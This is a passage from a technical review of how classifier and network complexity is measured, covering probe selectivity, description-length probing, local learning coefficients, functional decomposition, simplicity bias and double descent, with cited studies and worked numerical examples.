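All six probes score within 0.3 points of each other on the real task, but their control accuracy ranges from 64 to 93 percent. Cutting the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 lowers real-task accuracy by 0.1 points and roughly quadruples selectivity. Dropout, the usual way to constrain a probe, lowered the selectivity of both larger networks on this task. In a second task, finding the word on which another word grammatically depends, the probe with one hidden layer was more accurate on the random version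 (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3 percent).

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

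### Measuring a probe in bits

Selectivity requires a second task and, in practice, a search for a probe small enough to fail at it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured how many bits are needed to encode the part-of-speech labels with the probe's help. They used the same data and the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which had shown low selectivity. For the prequential code, they retrained the probe on growing shares of the data, starting with 0.1 percent and roughly doubling each time. Each cell in the table gives the real task first and the control task second. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word embeddings, which don't depend on context.

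| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Prequential code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags takes over 60 percent more bits. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units, it kept 33 and 49 inputs to the second and third weight layers for the real tags at layer 0. For the random tags it kept 214 and 137, so the probe used a much more complicated rule to reach a similar score.

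Code length also gave more consistent results than accuracy. Across ten probe settings at layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while code length was shorter for the real task in all ten. With one random seed, accuracy was 0.17 points higher for layer 1 than for layer 2, and with another the order reversed, but the two layers' code lengths remained clearly different.

Code length and selectivity don't always agree. For part of speech, both codes are shortest at layer 1, whereas selectivity is highest at layer 2. A probe can easily read word identity from layer 1, which lowers that layer's selectivity but doesn't count against it in the code length on the real task. Code length is the right measure for finding which layer makes the tags easiest to learn, but a researcher who worries that the probe has memorized words has reason to check selectivity too.

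Voita and Titov then replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. Probes on this random network still reached 95.7 percent accuracy for part of speech, compared with 97.8 percent for the trained network's first layer, but the prequential code grew from 192 to 294 kbits. The trained network had the shorter code in nearly every comparison across seven tasks. One exception was the variational code for coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) at layer 2, which was 56.8 kbits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one. The prequential code was still shorter for the trained network in that case, so the two codes can rank networks differently when the differences are small.

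Control tasks have critics as well. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. In a control task, a word such as "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, so the best model is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, though the paper's other evidence conflicted with that ranking. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Representations differ in how easily a probe can identify a word from them, so they account for some of that success.

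### Probing practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still use the control, adapting it to whatever a probe might memorize. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original word-by-word version. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that, for Chinese text in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the selectivity of linear probes for inflection rose from 0.05 at the first layer to 0.41 at the last. Selectivity stayed near zero at every layer for probes of the lexeme, a word's dictionary identity, as one would expect if recognizing a lexeme mostly means memorizing words.

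*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning let the model recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by average AUC margins of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences ten times for each of three seeds. Its control probes for parity scored between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 percent.

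A simpler check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes to predict, before a model starts to answer, whether its answer will be right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a majority vote over five answers, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.845 on the MATH problems, compared with 0.761 for a classifier that saw only word frequencies. On the AIME competition problems, the probe had an AUC of 0.765 and the word-frequency classifier 0.840, so the probe's score there is not evidence of information beyond the wording of the question.

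*Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports cross-entropy alongside accuracy. One of its probes picked the right answer out of four 66 percent of the time, but its held-out cross-entropy was 1.307, slightly worse than the 1.267 obtained by using only the frequencies of the four answers. The probe's probabilities are so poor that they don't shorten the code for the labels. Accuracy and code length can disagree in either direction, and a low cross-entropy requires well-judged confidence as well as correct choices.

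These checks are still not universal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as the standard remedy for over-flexible probes, but *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) finds that it hasn't been applied to the probe directions the paper examines and would need changes to apply there. Even a selective probe with a short code doesn't show that the network uses the information.

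### The volume of equivalent weights

The two-part codes in Blier and Ollivier's table were long because they encoded the weights more precisely than the classifier needed. Alice can round the weights as long as rounding barely changes the loss. If the region of equally good weights fills 1/1,024 of the space of possible weights, ten bits are enough to specify it. A larger region takes fewer bits, so a classifier with a large volume of equally good weights has a short description.

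The local learning coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced it as a complexity measure for neural networks, building on Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near the trained solution whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

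V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, adds a slow correction.

If a model has one parameter w and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4.

| Allowed increase ε | Width for w² | Width for w⁴ |
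|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the first interval shrinks by a factor of 10, so specifying w takes 3.3 more bits. The second interval shrinks only by a factor of about 3, which adds 1.7 bits.

In a regular model, every weight affects the function separately and the loss grows quadratically in every direction away from the minimum. The region of good weights is then an ellipsoid whose d axes have lengths proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is half the number of parameters.

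Neural networks are not regular. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by w1 and then by w2 computes w1·w2·x. If the right output is always zero, the loss is proportional to (w1·w2)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The region of good weights is therefore a cross rather than a small disc, and λ is 1/2 rather than 1, the value for a regular model with two weights.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected this to description length. They proved that some two-part code exceeds the best possible code, one that knows the true distribution, by only

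λ·ln n − (m − 1)·ln ln n

plus a bounded term, where n is the number of examples and the length is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The reason is that n examples can't distinguish losses that differ by much less than 1/n, so Alice can round until ε is about 1/n. With a million examples, the leading term is about 10 bits for the parameter with loss w² and 5 for the one with loss w⁴.

The best trade-off between fit and complexity therefore changes with the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and another has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. For n examples, the leading terms of the total length are n times the loss plus λ·ln n. The simpler solution has the shorter total length up to about 49,000 examples, and the more complex one does after that.

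### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly when there are millions of weights. The estimator of Lau and colleagues instead lets the weights wander around the trained solution w* and records how much the loss rises. It samples weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average training loss, β sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ pulls it back towards w*. The estimate is

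λ̂ = nβ·(average sampled loss − L(w*)).

For the loss w² without the pull, the sampled weights follow a bell curve. The average of w² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. In a network, the sampler takes small gradient steps on batches of data and adds random noise to each step.

Lau and colleagues applied this method to networks with up to 100 million parameters. The strongest check comes from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of matrices with no nonlinearity between them, because theory gives their true coefficient. Urdshals and colleagues report that sampling can recover it accurately. The true value is unknown for most other networks.

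*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) adds to the theoretical values available for comparison, with bounds for networks that have one hidden layer and a smooth activation function such as swish. The paper explains the bounds by analogy with shopping on a budget. The outgoing weights of redundant hidden units, those the true function doesn't need, set how many items the shopper wants, and their incoming weights set the budget. The prices are the powers in the activation function's Taylor series, and the shopper buys the cheapest items first. Twice the local learning coefficient is at most the number of items bought, counting fractions, plus the number of weights attached to the needed units.

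A network with one input, one output, ten swish units and no bias terms has 20 weights. The items have sizes 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, with one item of each size. Their total size can be at most the number of redundant units, and the upper bound on the coefficient is half the sum of the number of items that fit and the number of weights on the needed units. If the true function is zero, all ten units are redundant. The first three items and half of the fourth fit, so the coefficient is at most 1.75. If the true function needs three units, the other seven are redundant and three items fit. The needed units have six weights, so the coefficient is at most 4.5. A regular model with 20 weights would have a coefficient of 10 in both cases. For networks with one input, Kurumadani's bounds match the known exact values, but with two or more inputs the bounds can be higher.

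The sampler's sensitivity to its settings is a serious weakness. Its estimates should not depend on β, but in practice they do. Urdshals and colleagues note that the only theoretically justified value, β = 1/ln n, made their estimates unstable, so they used another. They also had to lower the step size from 0.001 for their smallest model to 0.000003 for their largest. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) likewise tuned the sampler for numerical stability, with 400 to 2,000 steps depending on the experiment. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the analyst must also decide how far from the solution counts as local. Estimates made with different settings are therefore not comparable, and the absolute value of a single estimate means little.

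### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues turned to compression for an independent check. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. A language model is also a classifier, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the saved copies ran from training step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each copy, the researchers estimated the coefficient and measured how far they could compress the model before its loss rose by 0.5.

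The researchers mainly used quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values. Over a large part of training, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated coefficient (R² of 0.98 or more), though the researchers left some copies out of these fits. They also tried factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with the product of smaller ones. Models with larger coefficients mostly tolerated less factorization, but the relationship flattened for the largest model late in training.

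According to the theory's formula, the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of rounding values, should grow in proportion to the coefficient. The plots show straight lines for the number of values, not its logarithm, though the two can look alike over a narrow range. More importantly, the coefficient and the number of values both rise during training, and any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate. A harder test would compare models at the same stage of training that differ in complexity for some other reason.

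The estimates are also puzzlingly small, in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights. If a 6.9-billion-parameter model had a coefficient of 500, the formula would give less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight at the tolerance of 0.5. The formula leaves out constants and holds only as the tolerance goes to zero, so this number is not a literal bit count, but it shows how far the experiment is from the theorem's conditions. The results support using the coefficient to follow one model through training with fixed settings, which is how Urdshals and colleagues used it.

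### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

One can also estimate the volume itself at a fixed tolerance. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, asked how likely random initialization is to produce weights that behave like the trained ones. They counted weights as equivalent if the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output probabilities and the trained network's was below 0.01 nats. Their method picks random directions from the trained weights and searches along each for the distance at which the divergence reaches 0.01 nats. The volume depends on that distance raised to the power of the number of weights, so the few directions with the longest distances account for most of the volume, and random sampling usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose used gradient statistics already stored by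 the optimizer to sample flatter directions more often, which raised the estimates enormously.

For Pythia 31M, the estimated probability was about 1 in 10^(360,000,000). This corresponds to a description length of 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits an ordinary number takes up in the stored file. Either the method still misses much of the volume, or the initialization is an inefficient code for weights that training has moved far from their starting values, or both. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how accurate their estimates are.

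Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. The researchers trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, then trained a "poisoned" version with an extra term that rewarded errors on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted its ordinary training data but predicted badly on new images. By the end of training it had the smaller volume, and hence the longer description, as the theory predicts. For much of training, though, it had the larger volume, which the researchers attribute to the extra term hindering its learning. The order reversed around step 30,000, when its losses on the validation images and the separate set diverged strongly.

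This study conflicts with the Pythia estimates in one respect. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance ε for Pythia 31M, the volume shrank with an exponent of half the parameter count, roughly 15 million, as in a regular model. The sampling estimates of the local learning coefficient were in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the results disagree because they required the same outputs rather than the same loss, or because their Gaussian weighting cuts off long flat directions. Their search method may also contribute. If the change in outputs grows with the square of the distance along every line they sample, the distance at which it reaches ε is proportional to √ε, and the method will give an exponent of half the parameter count even when flat directions exist between the lines.

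### Short descriptions that nobody can read

A short description of a classifier doesn't necessarily help a person understand it. For example, a program can generate a million weights from a short random seed. The seed, the generator and the architecture then describe the network briefly and exactly, but reading them reveals nothing about how it will classify a photograph. Rounding a network's weights to fewer distinct values also makes its file shorter without making its rule easier to understand.

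Even in the four-bit example, the subset code describes C as 1011, which is meaningful only to someone who has the codebook.

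## The shape of the learned function

An auditor who can query a classifier but not inspect its internals can still measure how its outputs change with its inputs. These measures don't depend on how the weights are arranged, so the auditor can use them to compare a kernel classifier with a forest of decision trees, even though the two models have no common set of weights to count or encode.

### Effects and interactions

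Functional decomposition splits a prediction function into a constant, an effect for each feature, and interactions between features:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + f₁…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ).

Two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals, in which the hour of the day affects predictions differently on working days and on other days. A single curve for the hour averages the two patterns and hides both.

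A function of p features has 2^p components, so a function of four bits has 16 and a function of a thousand genes has about 10³⁰¹. Analysts therefore rarely compute them all. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends looking at single-feature effects and selected pairs, and considering a larger interaction only if all the smaller ones inside it are significant. This is sensible if interactions weaken quickly as they involve more features, but it would miss the three-way interaction in classifier C, which has no smaller ones.

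The decomposition also needs a rule to make it unique, since adding an amount to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common rules by how they average over the features outside a component. A marginal decomposition draws values for those features without regard to the values of the features inside the component, while a conditional decomposition draws only values that occur together with them.

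Janzing and colleagues examined the same choice with their two-bit function, where the unused copy receives credit only under the conditional rule. On the four-bit data, the conditional rule also gives A, B and C identical components, since it never uses an input on which they differ. Shapley values depend on this choice too. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) showed that, under a marginal rule, a feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

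### Three measures for any model

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, turned the decomposition into three numbers.

The first measure is the number of features used. For each feature, the procedure draws some examples from the data and replaces the feature's value in each with a different value from the dataset. The feature counts as used if any prediction changes. A small sample can miss a feature that matters only in rare cases. For decision trees on the Boston housing data, the count differed from the true number by 0.28 features on average with 10 examples, 0.02 with 50 and zero with 500.

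The second measure, interaction strength, requires a curve for each feature's own effect. Molnar and colleagues use accumulated local effects (ALE). The method divides a feature's range into intervals. For each example in an interval, it compares the predictions with the feature set to the upper and lower ends, leaving the other features alone, and averages the differences. Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve, which is then shifted to have a mean of zero. Adding the constant and all the curves gives a version of the model without interactions, f₁. Interaction strength is the share of variation that f₁ fails to reproduce:

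IAS = Σ (f(xᵢ) − f₁(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f₀)².

A classifier that outputs 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise, has a mean output of 0.25. Switching either bit from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.5 on average. The version without interactions predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for the four inputs, where the classifier outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. Dividing by the variance of the outputs, 0.1875, gives an interaction strength of one third.

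The third measure, main effect complexity, describes how bent the single-feature curves are. The procedure fits a straight line to each curve and adds breakpoints until the line segments explain 95 percent of the curve's variance. It then counts the nonzero slopes and the segments beyond the first. A straight line or a single step between two flat levels scores 1, and a V shape scores 3. The model's score is the average over its features, with more weight on features that have larger effects.

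Molnar and colleagues applied the measures to seven kinds of model on four datasets. All four tasks involved predicting a number, but the measures also work on a classifier's scores. The table gives their results for predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight measurements.

| Model | Mean squared error | Main effect complexity | Interaction strength | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
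| Kernel support vector machine | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 8 |
| Random forest | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 8 |
| Linear regression | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 8 |
| Penalized linear regression | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 6 |
| Boosted additive model | 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.00 | 4 |
| Decision tree | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.09 | 3 |
| Decision tree of depth 2 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 1 |

The support vector machine and the random forest predict equally well, but the support vector machine has linear effects and weaker interactions. Molnar and colleagues suggest that one might prefer it for that reason. The model in the bottom row uses only one feature, so it can't have an interaction. Its measured interaction strength of 0.02 gives an idea of the measurement error, which presumably comes from the ALE curve's imperfect fit to the tree's steps.

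Weak interactions can still matter for accuracy. On the bicycle data, no model had an interaction strength above 0.07, and Molnar and colleagues conclude that effects without interactions seem to describe these data adequately. Yet the best model without interactions had a mean squared error 27 percent higher than the support vector machine's, though some of that difference may come from better single-feature curves. Interaction strength measures how much of the prediction comes from interactions, not how much they reduce the error.

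### Choosing a model by its shape

Molnar and colleagues propose selecting a model by the three measures as well as its prediction error. They tested this on 4,870 white wines with quality scores between 0 and 10, searching over six types of model for those that did well on all four criteria. The search returned 27 models, each with a different trade-off among the criteria. The table shows four of them.

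| Model | Mean absolute error | Main effect complexity | Interaction strength | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 8 | 0.41 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 11 |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 0.52 | 4.5 | 0.20 | 11 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 11 |
| Decision tree | 0.59 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 4 |

Replacing the most accurate model with one that eleven straight lines describe completely raises the error by 0.17 points. Whether the simpler model is worth the extra error depends on who has to read it, and the method leaves that choice to the analyst. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses similar criteria, but it counts the pairs of features that interact and, instead of measuring how much the curves bend, counts the features whose effect rises in some places and falls in others.

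Selecting models this way makes the common summaries more trustworthy. Single-feature curves describe a model exactly if it has no interactions, but if interactions are strong, a curve may slope upwards even though raising the feature lowers the prediction for many individuals. But the scores don't fully capture how easy a model is to read. As Molnar and colleagues acknowledge, a short decision tree can score badly on both interactions and main effects, although its few questions are easy to follow on paper. Their interaction score also combines interactions between pairs of features with those among larger groups. The H-statistic, which Herbinger and colleagues describe, is more specific because it gives the share of the variance that comes from one feature's interactions with all the others.

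### The four-bit classifiers on all sixteen inputs

If bits are written as −1 and +1, every function of four bits is a weighted sum of 16 terms: a constant and the products of one, two, three or four different bits. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, these terms are the components of the functional decomposition, and each product contributes variance equal to its squared weight. A has only the term x1, B has only x2, and C has only x1·x3·x4, so all of C's variance is in one three-way interaction.

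The degree of such a function is the number of bits in its largest term. Its average sensitivity is the average number of bits that would change the output if flipped on their own. Flipping x1 always changes A's output and no other bit affects it, so A has an average sensitivity of 1. Flipping any one of x1, x3 or x4 always changes C's output, so C has an average sensitivity of 3.

| Measure | A | B | C |
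|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Features used | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Interaction strength, all sixteen inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction strength, the four that occur | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over all sixteen inputs, C's single-feature curves are flat and its interaction is as strong as possible. Switching x1 from 0 to 1 raises C's output when x3 and x4 match and lowers it when they differ, and the two effects cancel. The effects of x3 and x4 cancel in the same way, so the version of C without interactions is a constant. Main effect complexity is undefined for C because the formula divides zero by zero. The H-statistic is 1 for x1, x3 and x4 and 0 for x2, so it also shows which features interact.

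x3 and x4 always match on the four inputs that occur. Switching x1 then always raises C's output, the ALE curve for x1 reproduces C exactly, and the interaction disappears. The support vector machine trained on these four inputs behaves the same way. Its score has an interaction strength of 0.18 over all sixteen inputs and zero over those four.

The number of features used and the average sensitivity both remain 3 for C even when the procedure starts from the four familiar inputs, because it changes x3 without changing x4 and so creates an input that never occurs. An analyst therefore has to state both which inputs the average covers and which altered inputs the method creates. For correlated features, the choice of altered inputs can matter more than the difference between two models.

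### Regions, frequencies and truth tables

Research on neural networks often uses three other measures of shape. The first is the number of linear regions. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces, and this measure counts the pieces into which the network divides the input space. The second is frequency content, the share of a function's variation that comes from rapid oscillations when the function is written as a sum of waves. For functions of bits, the products replace the waves and a product's frequency is the number of bits in it, so C has a higher frequency than A. The third is Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is computed from the truth table, the list of outputs for every input in a fixed order. It grows with the number of phrases into which a standard compression algorithm splits that list.

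With the sixteen inputs in numerical order, the truth tables are:

| Classifier | Outputs | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0000000011111111 | 3 |
| B | 0000111100001111 | 4 |
| C | 0110011010011001 | 6 |

B counts as more complex than A only because x1 comes first in the ordering. Listing the inputs by x2 first would make A the more complex one. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) acknowledge in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the order is not a property of the function, but argue that its influence is negligible as long as the order is simple. Its influence is visible here because the table has only sixteen outputs.

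### Networks prefer simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity to study which functions a network computes before any training. Their network had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. Seven yes/no inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could compute almost all of them. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded the function each time.

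Some functions appeared repeatedly, which would almost certainly not happen if every function were equally likely. The estimated probabilities spanned as many orders of magnitude as could be measured with a sample of that size. All the frequent functions had low complexity, but not all simple functions were frequent, so complexity sets only an upper limit on a function's probability. That limit falls exponentially as complexity rises. The pattern also held for other complexity measures, including one based on sensitivity to flipped bits.

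The results for random weights don't yet explain what training finds. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the small network many times, using two variants of gradient descent because the plain version failed to fit the training data on this task. They compared how often training produced each function with the probability that random weights would produce it, given that the function fits the training data. The two agreed closely, with some scatter.

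The preference for simple functions was always present in these networks, so some other property could still explain their good predictions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the preference by changing the spread of initial weights in networks with the tanh activation function, where a wider spread weakens it. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with a wide spread predicted much worse than networks with a narrow one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

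Counting explains the size of the effect, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found this near-balance for the narrow spread. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions at complexity 100 would together be 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more likely than those at complexity zero. Even in the networks with the widest spread, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, yet complex functions were so numerous that training usually produced one.

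Multiplying the measured preference by the chance that a function fits the training data gave a good prediction of the complexity of the functions that training found. This makes the experiment with bits more convincing than a correlation alone. On the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, a wider spread of initial weights likewise produced more complex random functions and worse predictions, but those systems were too large for the same calculation. The spread may affect training in other ways, so the image results are weaker evidence about the cause.

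A preference for simple functions helps a learner because the targets people care about tend to be simple in the same sense. Averaged over every possible target, a learner with this preference is no more accurate than one that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data.

### Is a simpler function safer?

A preference for simple functions can also make a network ignore predictive features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label but need boundaries of different complexity. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows.

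Shah and colleagues trained several types of network on a dataset in which each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough for perfect accuracy. The first feature separated the classes with a single cut. Each of the other 49 arranged the classes in five alternating bands, which take four cuts to separate. To see which features mattered, the researchers then scrambled feature values among the examples. Scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 complex features at once left accuracy unchanged and the networks' scores essentially the same.

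The networks could learn the bands. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100 percent accuracy with the complex ones. Raising the number of complex features to 249 made no difference while the simple feature was present.

The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Such a network would classify a truck as a car with high confidence if a zero appeared above it.

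In these experiments the simple feature was at least as predictive as the others. Shah and colleagues then weakened it so that the best rule using it alone would be right 95 percent of the time, while complex features with seven bands still allowed perfect accuracy. The networks again used only the simple feature. They scored 94 to 95 percent on test data, and scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50 percent. On the training data they scored 98 to 99.9 percent, which is more than the simple feature allows, so they had apparently memorized many of the remaining examples without learning the rule based on the complex features. A search over learning rates and three other training settings didn't help.

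By contrast, the support vector machine in the four-bit example split its weight between two copies because that gave a wider margin. A classifier that used all 50 features in the first dataset would also have a wider margin. An attacker would have to alter many features to change its answer, whereas a small change to one feature could change the trained networks' answers. For a simplified version of the data, Shah and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads a network with one hidden layer to this narrow-margin solution. Two standard remedies, averaging several networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not get the networks to use the complex features.

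These findings are compatible with those of Mingard and colleagues, who cite them as a warning that too strong a preference for simple functions makes complex ones hard to find. The preference reduces error when the simplest rule that fits the data is the right one, but it leads the network to a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler. The surgical ink and hospital markers in the medical cases look like such shortcuts, though those studies did not measure how simple the features were.

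The main doubt is how far the result extends beyond data built to demonstrate it. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it extends further. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the early demonstrations used partly artificial data because features are easier to define there. They give a general definition and establish the bias under it, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. A model can perform worse on a group whose examples are harder to learn than another's, even when both groups are equally common in the training data. The constrained training by Teney and colleagues suggests that the bias may also be avoidable.

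*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues, contrary to Occam's razor, that if a problem has resisted engineers for decades, a trivial solution that passes the test is probably a shortcut. Its method trains a small, weak network on the same data and treats that network's success as a warning. This can reveal that an easy rule exists, but someone still has to decide whether the rule is legitimate, because some problems are easy. In the four-bit example, the weak network would succeed by copying x1 or x2, but its success would not show which sensor was about to fail.

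## Whether the measures agree and predict performance

A useful measure of complexity should be related to error on new data. The textbook view implies a U-shaped curve, with test error lowest at moderate complexity. The best-known challenge to this view is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as researchers add parameters. Whether the second fall appears depends on which measure of complexity they plot error against.

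### The second descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the double descent curve and found it in neural networks, decision trees, boosting and linear regression. Test error peaked near the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit every training label exactly. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) traces similar observations back to 1995.

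Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. With as many features as examples, only one set of coefficients fits all the labels, noise included, and those coefficients can be enormous. With more features there are many exact fits, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest norm. For n examples and p independent, normally distributed features, label noise of variance σ² gives predictions on new inputs a variance of

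σ²·p/(n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1, and σ²·n/(p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1.

Both expressions grow without bound as p approaches n. With 100 features, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 90 raises this variance from about σ² to 10σ², so extra data can make predictions worse.

The number of parameters doesn't determine where test error peaks for deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the peak occurs where effective model complexity, the largest number of examples a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, is close to the number of training examples. As *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* explains, they hypothesize that any change that raises effective model complexity will lower test error if the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may raise it if the two are close. Longer training also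 increases the number of examples a network can fit, so a single network can pass through the peak during training. The hypothesis is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how far "well below" or "well above" is. Effective model complexity is also often impossible to calculate for very large models.

Many practitioners will never see the peak. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues found it most prominent with added label noise and weaker with early stopping. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the peak generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size.

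### Two ways of adding parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reran the experiments that didn't involve neural networks, mainly on 10,000 MNIST digits. They argue that each double descent plot joins two different scales end to end.

Decision trees are the clearest case. In the original experiment, Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree grow more and more leaves. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, and it stops growing earlier if every leaf contains a single class. To keep adding parameters, they then averaged an increasing number of fully grown trees into a forest, and the second descent began at this switch.

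Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. When they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, test error either followed a U shape or fell and levelled off. When they added trees with the number of leaves fixed, test error fell and never rose. They could move the peak in test error, or remove it, by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier.

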